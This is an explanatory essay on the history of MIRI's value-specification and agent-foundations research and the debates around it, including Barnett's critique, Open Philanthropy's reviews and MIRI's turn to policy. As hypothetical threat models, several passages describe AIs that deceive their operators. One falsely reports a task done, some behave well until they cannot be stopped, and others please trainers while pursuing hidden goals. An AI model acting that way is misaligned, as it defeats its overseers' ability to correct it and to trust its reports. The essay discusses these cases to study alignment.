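In "Value Specification", the last technical chapter of the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer and steals resources, wrecks the environment with robotic laboratories and kidnaps people to experiment on. Its makers wanted none of this, but they had relied on knowledge that people share and rarely state. Soares and Fallenstein thought that writing out people's full intentions for a machine was "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".

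They also wrote that a system clever enough to work out its makers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway.

MIRI proposed that the machine learn values from examples. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but programmers can train a system on labelled photographs. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015), released in January 2015 as the last of six papers supporting MIRI's agenda, discussed doing the same with values. It considered a system that learns from rated outcomes and explained why the ratings might teach it the wrong thing.

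If a machine is given examples that rate happy people high and suffering people low, a simple rule that fits them all is that human-shaped things acting happy are valuable. A machine that learned this rule might build mechanical puppets. The programmers would not think to include a puppet marked "worthless", because almost every happy human-shaped thing that people have ever met was roughly two metres tall and mattered morally. A machine that only counts happy figures would also make them small, since a figure a hundredth as tall needs about a millionth of the material, so the machine could make a million times as many.

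Soares wanted a system that would notice what its examples leave open and ask about it. But it would have to ask the important questions early. It might spend the first week asking about wind patterns and the second about elevation, and not ask whether the figures in its examples need brains until the programmers had lost interest.

A machine that understood people well could infer that they care more about brains than about breezes. Soares therefore considered a "do what I mean" design, which would model the operator, extract her preferences from the model and rate outcomes accordingly. Inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique of this kind, infers someone's goals from their behaviour. The existing versions described those goals in terms of what the person observes, and Soares gave an example of how that goes wrong. The operator asks the machine to hide a friend who is in danger.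 It could abandon the friend, spend what it saved on the operator and report that the friend is safe. If she believes the report, then as far as she can observe, her friend is safe and her own life is better, which looks like the outcome she prefers.

The machine might also change the operator so that she is easier to please. Forbidding it to influence her would not work, because every question it asks influences her a little.

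Soares called this ability "critical in the long run" but hard to make immediate progress on. He ended the paper by saying that all the other precautions exist to prevent disaster, while "it is value learning which could enable success".

### The broom and the strawberry

Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford in May 2016, and Soares gave a similar one at Google, whose transcript MIRI published in 2017 as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Both used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. In the transcript, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey's own scoring would also subtract 10 if the workshop floods and a million if somebody dies, and it would include other things he cares about.

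If the broom is already 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will still fetch another bucket to become 99.95% sure, because its expected score rises by 0.0005. If that bucket carries a 1% chance of a flood, Mickey's scoring, which subtracts 10 for a flood, gives an expected loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, about 200 times the gain. Soares thought that leaving things Mickey cares about out of the broom's score was only half the problem. The other half was that a maximiser never finishes, because it can always become slightly more certain.

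Later in the talk he said the critical work was "mostly in designing an effective value learning process", and in making sure that the part of the system that searches for good actions is correctly connected to the resulting goal. He thought this connection involved the most neglected, tractable and important safety problems. He then said "the most important part of the alignment problem" was being able to look inside a system and confirm that it is pursuing the goals its training was meant to select.

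In the transcript, Soares also responded to people who expected that programmers could simply tell an AI to be good because it would understand plain instructions. He said a system might learn a great deal about human language and concepts and use that knowledge to pursue its existing objective. In his view, nothing would make the knowledge "leak out" and change that objective.

In the Stanford talk, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* abridges, Yudkowsky used a longer version of his smiling-face story to explain why alignment is hard. The AI proposes giving people heroin to make them smile, and its programmers add a penalty for drugs. As it gets smarter, it plans to make people's brains produce their own opiates instead. By now it understands its programmers well enough to know they would object and rewrite its goal, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it.

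In the abstract of *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked whether someone who could formally specify a powerful agent's preferences could get it to safely put one strawberry on a plate. The question assumes you can give the agent any preferences you like, so the remaining difficulty is knowing which preferences to write. Hardly any of that difficulty comes from the richness of human morality, since the task is only to move a strawberry. *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the abstract of a talk at New York University that October, lists "simple tasks" alongside human values as things it would be hard to aim a machine at.

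### Barnett's argument

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett used these texts against MIRI. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, began by saying what he was not claiming. He agreed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values, and that it had always seen a further difficulty in making an AI care about them. His argument was about a third thing:

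1. MIRI thought it would be hard, and important, to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
2. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, comes close to being such a function. People can ask it about an outcome and read the answer.
3. At least one part of the problem has therefore turned out easier than MIRI said, and MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic.

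The function differs from mere understanding because people can use it. An AI that understands human values might lie about them or say nothing, but a function that reports them could, in principle, serve as another machine's goal.

Barnett's quotations included the agenda's chapter, Soares's remark that human preferences are "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory", and his sentence about the critical work. Barnett pointed out that Yudkowsky had explained why alignment is hard with a story about programmers who choose the wrong goal. He also quoted an Arbital page on meta-utility functions, the rules an agent would use to work out its goal from evidence. According to that page, every formal proposal for a suitable one had failed immediately as of 2017.

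He guessed that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late for anyone to use that ability. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied "Well said." Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language models so early.

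Barnett also anticipated the objection that matching an average person's judgement is not enough. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky had described the missing information as the judgements "you would make". Barnett took this to mean an ordinary person's judgements, not those of an idealised humanity.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that MIRI had always meant getting human values into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting them into its predictions. He said the complexity of value mattered because more detail would have to reach the AI's goal intact. In his view, GPT-4's knowledge of ethics helped only as much as good ball bearings would help someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett objected that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

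According to a comment that Barnett quoted, Soares remembered past discussions the same way, with everyone assuming that an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some people and work out what they value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Soares had also written that the alignment problem was mostly about "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all" and much less about choosing the target.

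Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one at a time. The AI in the 2016 story talks to its programmers in English and knows what they would object to, so its problem is not ignorance of what they want. When Soares wrote about extracting preferences from a model of a person, Bensinger took him to mean something like finding the part of the AI that represents what people want and connecting it to the AI's goal. A model that answers moral questions does not accomplish this.

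He recalled that in 2014 MIRI had reluctantly chosen the name "value specification" for whatever part of alignment would remain once people could get an AI to reliably maximise diamonds. That remainder had seemed a "smallish but nontrivial part of the problem". He conceded that the term was vague and that MIRI's use of it had probably caused needless confusion. He also thought MIRI should have said more about inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained system ends up with the goal its training was meant to give it.

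### What is a moral adviser good for?

Bensinger asked what problem GPT-4 solved, since an AI could already ask a person. Another reply to Barnett similarly argued that a few lines of code can dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good, but nobody thinks this makes alignment easier. A commenter called this a bad analogy because a person on the telephone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model built into the AI could follow its whole train of thought and judge every step.

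The commenter is right that the model would be a far more practical adviser. It would still be dangerous as a goal, because a powerful search for highly rated outcomes tends to find ones that the model rates too highly. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is terrible but the model rates it above every good plan. Someone who asks the model about ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a plan. A machine that searches a million plans for the highest rating will find about a hundred of them and choose one.

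A human judge would have the same weakness, so the example doesn't show that GPT-4 is worse at ethics than people. It shows that Barnett's standard, the judgement of an ordinary person, may be high enough for advice but too low for a maximiser. Some of MIRI's defenders made this argument, saying that people's answers to moral questions are different from their values. Barnett could reply that nobody has to build a maximiser, and that developers were already getting useful, limited work out of AI systems without one.

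Another commenter suggested measuring how complicated a goal is for an AI that already has a good picture of the world. Suppose human values take a billion bits to write out from scratch, but the AI has a million concepts and one of them matches those values. Picking out that concept takes only about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If so, the complexity of value is much less of an obstacle than it looked in 2007. But training still has to select the right concept, and a similar one, such as "what people say is good", would fit nearly all the same training examples.

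Bensinger argued in the comments that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad goals, much as Yudkowsky had argued to Steinhardt in 2013. A commenter objected that developers choose what training penalises, so they can make it penalise bad goals too. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that pleasing its trainers is the best way to be allowed to. It behaves exactly like an AI that wants what they want, so training would not change it. The example explains why such an AI would persist once it exists, but not how training that rewards good behaviour at every step would produce one, as the commenter doubted it would.

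Some participants doubted that predicting and preferring were clearly distinct in a language model, which produces its answers and its actions in the same way. One asked what evidence there was that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not also have some.

### Sorting the evidence by date

MIRI's public texts from these years are better evidence of its views than its researchers' recollections in 2023, when they had a position to defend. The recollections still matter for questions the texts don't answer, such as why MIRI chose a particular name.

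| When | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Yudkowsky's guess that finding the right meta-utility function was 10 percent of the work | Values were the smaller part, though he also called learning moral concepts very difficult |
| 2014–15 | The agenda and Soares's paper on value learning | Nobody could write values out by hand, and understanding them would not be enough |
| 2016 | Yudkowsky's two talks | Programmers would choose bad goals, even for simple tasks, and the AI would know that they objected |
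| 2017 | Soares's talk | Value learning was critical, and checking the system's actual goals was the most important part |
| 2023 | Bensinger's account of the term "value specification" | How MIRI's staff remembered the size of the problem |

Barnett's quotations show that MIRI thought it was hard to state what people want in a form a machine could use, and that it emphasized this difficulty in its public explanations. In its examples, the broom's score is incomplete and the programmers make a bad choice by selecting smiles as the goal. Someone who learned about alignment from those talks could reasonably conclude that a good rating function would be major progress.

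MIRI's side is right that the distinction between knowing values and having them predates 2023. Yudkowsky drew it for sceptics in 2013, and the agenda's chapter on values and Soares's paper both repeat it, using the same example about contraception.

The word "smallish" has weaker support because it comes from Bensinger's memory nine years later. But Yudkowsky's 10 percent figure supports the same conclusion, and he gave it before language models could have influenced his answer. MIRI did think that specifying values was the smaller part of the problem, but it did not think it was easy, and it published nothing in these years suggesting that a learning system would soon do it about as well as people.

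How far MIRI should have changed its mind depends on whether a good rating function makes the larger part of the problem easier, and the quotations cannot settle that. Yudkowsky thought it would help a little if models that think in human language turned out to be central to advanced AI. He thought the success of deep learning was much worse news, because the resulting networks are so hard to understand.

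### The argument after GPT-4

Language models have become far more capable since 2023, and Barnett's expectation that they would keep improving at moral questions was sound. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that restates his side of the exchange with Barnett. The note is another recollection of what he meant in 2007, written 17 years later.

Practice has moved toward Barnett's view. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude describes the character it wants in ordinary prose and leaves much of the application to the model's judgement. Soares and Fallenstein had thought it implausible that anyone could write out people's full intentions for a machine. Anthropic did not need to write them out in full, because its models could already fill in most of what the prose leaves out.

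In his replies to Barnett, Yudkowsky said that the targets worth aiming for were ideas such as corrigibility and low impact, which are not part of everyday human life and so would be missing from the text that models learn from. A commenter answered that people write about those ideas too. The chapter on human oversight in Anthropic's constitution explains something close to corrigibility in plain English, so a model can at least learn what it means. But Anthropic can describe the values it wants and still not be sure that a model has them, which is the gap Soares wrote about in 2015.

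More recent disagreement has mostly been about that gap. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that current training methods give AIs strange drives that happen to earn high scores, and that these would lead to catastrophe in a much more powerful system. An AI could have such drives and still answer moral questions perfectly. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay written in response, accepts that the concern has merit but treats it as less worrying than the book does.

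One of Barnett's commenters thought that current models did care about people's preferences to some extent, and that the open question was whether this would survive in much more powerful systems. As a more practical test, he said he would become more optimistic if developers could build a model that no cleverly worded request could push into violating its training, without relying on separate filters to catch its mistakes.

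## Were these problems really prerequisites for safe AI?

MIRI's researchers believed that people probably could not reliably give a very capable machine any goal without better theories of reasoning and choice. Steinhardt and Amodei doubted this in 2013, as did most of the specialists who advised one of MIRI's main funders in 2016. The two sides were often arguing about different claims, because a theory can be necessary in several ways.

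Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the arguments by what the theory is supposed to do. Engineers might need it to build a safe AI, in which case it would describe rational action so exactly that someone could write an agent from scratch and know why it acts as it does. Demski said in 2020 he expected this to become possible at some point.

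People might instead need a theory for checking AIs that somebody else has built, by whatever method. This is much harder than building one safe design, because the theory has to cover every possible agent, including trained networks that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for this, although some critics seemed to think MIRI wanted it. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, wanted such a theory. He compared it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict things they could never work out in practice from the basic laws.

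The argument from deconfusion requires only that people who understand agency better will notice more problems and repair them more easily, even if nobody ever completes an exact theory. Wei Dai made an even more modest argument, that research on decision theory helps people see how an AI with a faulty way of making decisions might go wrong. He did not claim that this research mattered more than other safety work.

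| What the theory is for | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Building a safe AI | An exact theory exists, researchers find it in time, and developers build with it |
| Predicting what any AI will do | An exact theory exists that also covers systems nobody designed by hand |
| Thinking clearly about AI | Better concepts help people align an AI, even without an exact theory |
| Understanding some failures | Some future AIs go wrong in ways the theory describes |

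Calling the theory a prerequisite also means claiming that other methods will fail without it. Rice and Manheim included this claim when they wrote the whole argument as a logical formula. Because the claim is about other people's research, MIRI could not have established it by making progress on its own problems.

In 2017 MIRI wrote that it did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of general AI after building them, at least not without delays of several years. It wanted them to choose a kind that people could understand from the beginning, and it also hoped its research would help them identify one. To help with that choice, the theory had to be ready before developers committed to a method.

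### How an opaque system might get the wrong goal

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote up the main motivations for this research in early 2017, as MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced. She distinguished reasoning that an AI does in ways its designers understand from reasoning inside parts they do not understand. AlphaGo's designers understood how it searched through possible moves and how it learned by playing against itself, but they did not understand in the same way what its neural network was doing when it suggested a move.

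Her version of MIRI's concern runs roughly as follows:

1. The first AIs powerful enough to decide the world's future will be good at planning for results in the real world.
2. If AI development continues on its usual course, this planning will not happen in the parts that designers understand.
3. It will therefore happen in the parts they do not understand.
4. Planning that arises in this way tends to come with a more or less random goal.
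5. The first such AIs will therefore have goals that conflict with people's interests, and the result will be a catastrophe.

The essay grew out of a conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was most sceptical of step 1. He thought the first very powerful systems might plan only within limited fields, as AlphaGo does. He was also inclined to think that training would push an AI's goal towards something reasonable. Taylor doubted this, because AIs with very different goals would often behave alike, and training can select only for behaviour.

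The argument shows at most that the usual course is dangerous. Taylor listed several ways to avoid the danger, and a theory of good reasoning was only one of them. People could do the long-term planning themselves and use AIs as limited tools, or they could learn to align an opaque system directly, which was Christiano's programme. She also admitted that nobody had clearly argued that problems such as decision theory were the right way to study good reasoning. The choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to put into words.

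Soares, commenting on the essay, said he did not think people had to understand good planning before they could build a very capable AI. He would have been less worried if they had to, since nobody could then build a dangerous AI without learning a good deal about how it worked. He thought people who understood planning would be better able to put it in parts of the system they could inspect.

Step 2 has held up well, since a trained network does most of the reasoning in today's language models. The dispute is now about step 4. These networks learn mostly from text written by people, and developers then reward answers that people approve of, so there is no obvious reason to expect a random goal. But Taylor's point about behaviour still applies, because we can't tell from a good answer why the system gave it.

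### Is intelligence more like momentum or like fitness?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, traced his doubts about agent foundations to his disagreement with an attitude he called "realism about rationality". He thought people drawn to MIRI's research expected intelligence to be like momentum, which physicists can define exactly as mass times velocity and prove things about. He expected it to be more like evolutionary fitness, since human brains and neural networks are both messy. Fitness is a useful idea, but no biologist can write a simple equation that calculates it from an animal's traits, because it depends on the animal's whole body and environment. Christiano had a similar intuition, according to a summary by Taylor that Rice and Manheim cite.

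Demski, who was doing this research, agreed that rationality was closer to fitness but did not think this mattered much. Biologists cannot calculate an animal's fitness from a formula, but they still needed the theory of evolution to explain why living things resemble one another. They have also built theories on fitness, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought this comparison helped the critics. To learn how antidepressants work, it is more useful to study what happens when an animal takes one than to study reproductive fitness. Shah also doubted that anyone could build very far on an inexact theory. Programmers can add two numbers in Python without thinking about the chip underneath, and can stack many layers of software on top, because the addition practically always works. If each layer were right only 90%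 of the time, and the errors were independent, five layers would all be right only 59% of the time.

Demski answered with an example from computer security. Engineers can protect a system without an exact model of the attacker. They look for an argument that relies on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Three independent assumptions that are each 99% likely will all hold about 97% of the time. Nobody has yet produced such an argument for an advanced AI, so his example shows what success would look like but not whether theoretical work can achieve it.

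Demski and Shah were about equally pessimistic that the theory would be ready in time to affect real systems. Demski worked on it anyway because he thought people had little chance without it. They disagreed mainly about the alternatives, and less about the nature of intelligence.

A commenter on Ngo's essay drew a comparison with flight instead. A full explanation of how birds fly is enormously complicated, but engineers needed very little of it to build aircraft that are faster and simpler than birds. This is a good reason to think that someone could design an understandable AI without first explaining the human mind. It is less encouraging about trained networks, because training one is more like breeding a bird than designing an aircraft.

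### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, whose executive director was Karnofsky, evaluated the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI supplied five recent results it considered noteworthy. Four concerned uncertainty about mathematics, and the other was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on proof software that reasons about itself. Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah to assess them. It also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who ran its work on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda was supposed to make AI safer.

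The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as the main exception. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

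Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and there were reasons for caution. It had asked for a selection of papers that favoured newer staff and avoided older work MIRI might have written with Christiano, since he was now one of the judges. Logical induction was not yet written up, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Two of the four advisers, Steinhardt and Amodei, had argued against MIRI's strategy three years earlier. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

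MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the unfavourable reviews were weak evidence about the research, and donors had very few ways to find out whether it was going well.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement and partly to recognise that MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) announced the $500,000 grant as its largest so far.

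Open Philanthropy made its next grant sooner than expected, giving $3.75 million over three years and aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of its advisers' opinions, but it was more confident that the research had some real chance of proving extremely valuable. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, made in February 2019.

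The review of logical induction corrected the earlier impression that MIRI's mathematics was mediocre, but it provided little evidence on whether safe AI depends on that mathematics. Open Philanthropy made the 2017 grant because it saw a modest chance of a very large benefit, without assuming that safe AI requires this work.

### Dewey's estimate

Dewey published his view of highly reliable agent design in 2017 and accepted much of MIRI's argument. He agreed that Hutter's AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason and choose, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they couldn't describe what it was doing in a way that made them confident in it. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide such a description.

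He thought the work had about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. If the theory reached maturity and people did little other alignment research, he thought there was about a 20% chance that it would significantly help them build aligned systems. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research. He was about 75% confident that other approaches were more promising, especially training AIs to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

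Dewey's main reason was that he knew of no case in which a complete description from first principles had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff's ideal predictor came closest, but neither seemed to have been useful in that way. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit. Soares replied that AIXI had added little because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He thought probability theory was a better example, since researchers use it to justify and choose their methods.

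Dewey also counted it against MIRI's theoretical work that few AI researchers supported it. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style had put them off. He believed it had put off professional philosophers, few of whom had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which seemed to him a significant advance. But AI researchers had become interested in other topics that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility and value specification, so he did not think style could fully explain why so few supported the theoretical work.

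Learning from people appealed to Dewey because it did not have to work perfectly. An AI with only a rough idea of what people want would know that they do not want it to kill or manipulate them. Developers could also train it to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help. If a lack of basic theory turned out to be dangerous, he thought some failures would probably happen early, while the systems were still weak enough for researchers to learn from what went wrong.

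Soares defended the need for early theory with an example from the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording the text's length. The decision looked minor, but it still causes security holes. Soares thought the early design of an AI could contain similar mistakes, which would make the finished system extremely hard to align.

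Soares also said that a serious flaw would most likely not cause a catastrophe. The system might not work, or it might be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. If a careful team failed, he thought, it would most likely be because it could see that its AI was misaligned but couldn't fix it in any reasonable time. MIRI had often defended theoretical work by arguing that the first failure to reveal a problem might be a disaster. Soares now allowed that developers would often get a warning, which brought him closer to Dewey, but they still disagreed about whether developers could do much with a warning that came so late.

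Dewey nevertheless wanted somebody to pursue the research. Few other funders or AI researchers were likely to support it, so a 10% chance that it would be very useful was enough to justify a small programme. He thought MIRI was already about the right size.

### Leaving the next AI to the last one

Christiano disagreed with MIRI about which problems people had to solve themselves. MIRI's researchers worried that a safe AI might someday build an unsafe one, and they considered preventing this part of the job. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he said he was happy to leave that problem to the AI. He expected people to make only a few large changes before AIs became much more intelligent than people, and he expected those AIs to know far more about the systems they were changing. He wanted to leave the AIs in about as good a position as people had been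 in.

On this view, people need to align only one generation of AI well enough that it wants to align the next and is able to, so they don't need a theory that covers a million generations of successors. The Löbian obstacle is then a problem for a more capable researcher, if it is a problem at all. MIRI had a reason to object, since one of its tests in 2014 was whether people could safely leave a problem to an AI, and an AI with a slightly wrong goal would align its successor with that goal. Christiano was relying on a roughly corrigible AI to help people correct such errors.

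Christiano compared the task to breeding. He thought it might well be possible to breed an animal modestly smarter than people that was also docile and friendly. MIRI's researchers answered that it would not stay friendly if its intelligence or circumstances changed radically. Christiano did not see why it had to, because he wanted a slightly superhuman creature that would help him breed the next one.

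Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment on paper in advance, for systems built much like existing ones, and he thought MIRI's estimate was close to zero. He saw past failures as much weaker evidence against success than MIRI did. In his experience, people could make several casual attempts at a technical problem, get nowhere, and still solve it after ten years of effort.

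Three years later, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano separated two claims that he thought Yudkowsky often conflated. He accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. If he is right, the warnings that Dewey expected are very valuable, and researchers do not have to rely on theory alone.

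### How MIRI judged its own programme

MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their research before most of their critics' predictions could be tested. In 2017 MIRI began a secretive, engineering-heavy search for a more transparent kind of AI. In December 2020 Soares reported that this research had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI still gave some support to agent foundations in 2021 and 2022, while its leaders looked for a better plan.

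In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he did not see a way out through hard work alone. Rob Bensinger said in 2022 that some of MIRI's research had produced results, but too slowly for the time that Soares and Yudkowsky thought remained before general AI. He said the two leaders did not know which problems people had to solve, and hoped that hundreds of researchers would try hundreds of approaches and that many would then move to whichever one worked. In 2014 MIRI had been much more willing to name the problems that deserved attention first.

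MIRI then moved further from technical research. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and the public had reacted to warnings about AI better than MIRI had expected. In a poll in late 2023, its researchers' median estimate was that general AI was nine years away.

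Yudkowsky and Soares went further and argued that people at their current level of ability should not attempt technical alignment at all. They wanted to increase human intelligence first, for example by running emulations of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to the people who resulted. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, where they said they thought research was still MIRI's greater strength and suggested using its experience with agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for stopping to a general audience in their book.

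By moving to policy, MIRI admitted that its programme had not delivered in time. Its leaders still believed that safe AI required the understanding they had been looking for, and they wanted to stop AI development because they thought people still lacked it. Critics could reasonably find this frustrating, since neither the slow progress of the theory nor the success of other methods had persuaded MIRI that the theory was unnecessary.

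### What trained systems show

MIRI's theories have so far played almost no part in the design of real systems. Companies built today's strongest AIs by training large neural networks, without using logical induction or functional decision theory. These systems answer moral questions sensibly, follow most instructions, and refuse many harmful requests, mainly because developers trained them on human writing and on judgements of the models' answers. This approach is fairly close to what Dewey recommended. Open Philanthropy's advisers were right that MIRI's agenda would be of little direct use if deep learning succeeded quickly.

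That is strong evidence against the idea that people need an exact theory to build an AI that usually behaves well. But it does not settle MIRI's claim, which was about AIs smarter than people. Developers also depart from Dewey's plan when they reward a model for getting the right result on a programming task, because that reward does not depend on whether a person would approve of the reasoning. MIRI also hoped to steer developers towards a more understandable kind of AI, but has so far failed because developers chose their method before any such theory was ready.

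AIs also now help to build their successors, as MIRI had long expected, though the process is very different from a tiling agent's. A model may write code for its successor, but the successor gets its goals from training, and people can test it before they use it. That favours Christiano, who had expected self-improvement to matter less than MIRI did. But if AI research speeds up as models do more of it, people will have less time to examine each generation and will depend more on the models doing the research being trustworthy. That would make it more pressing to answer MIRI's old question about what people can safely leave to an AI.

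In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano described evidence from trained systems that would change his mind. One example was an AI that behaved well to win people's trust and betray them later, despite a modest effort to prevent this. He also wanted to see whether models learn things that simple overseers miss and use them in ways that lead to bad results. Researchers can look for both without a theory of tiling or logical uncertainty. But behavioural tests alone might not reveal the first kind of AI, because it would have a reason to behave well in them.
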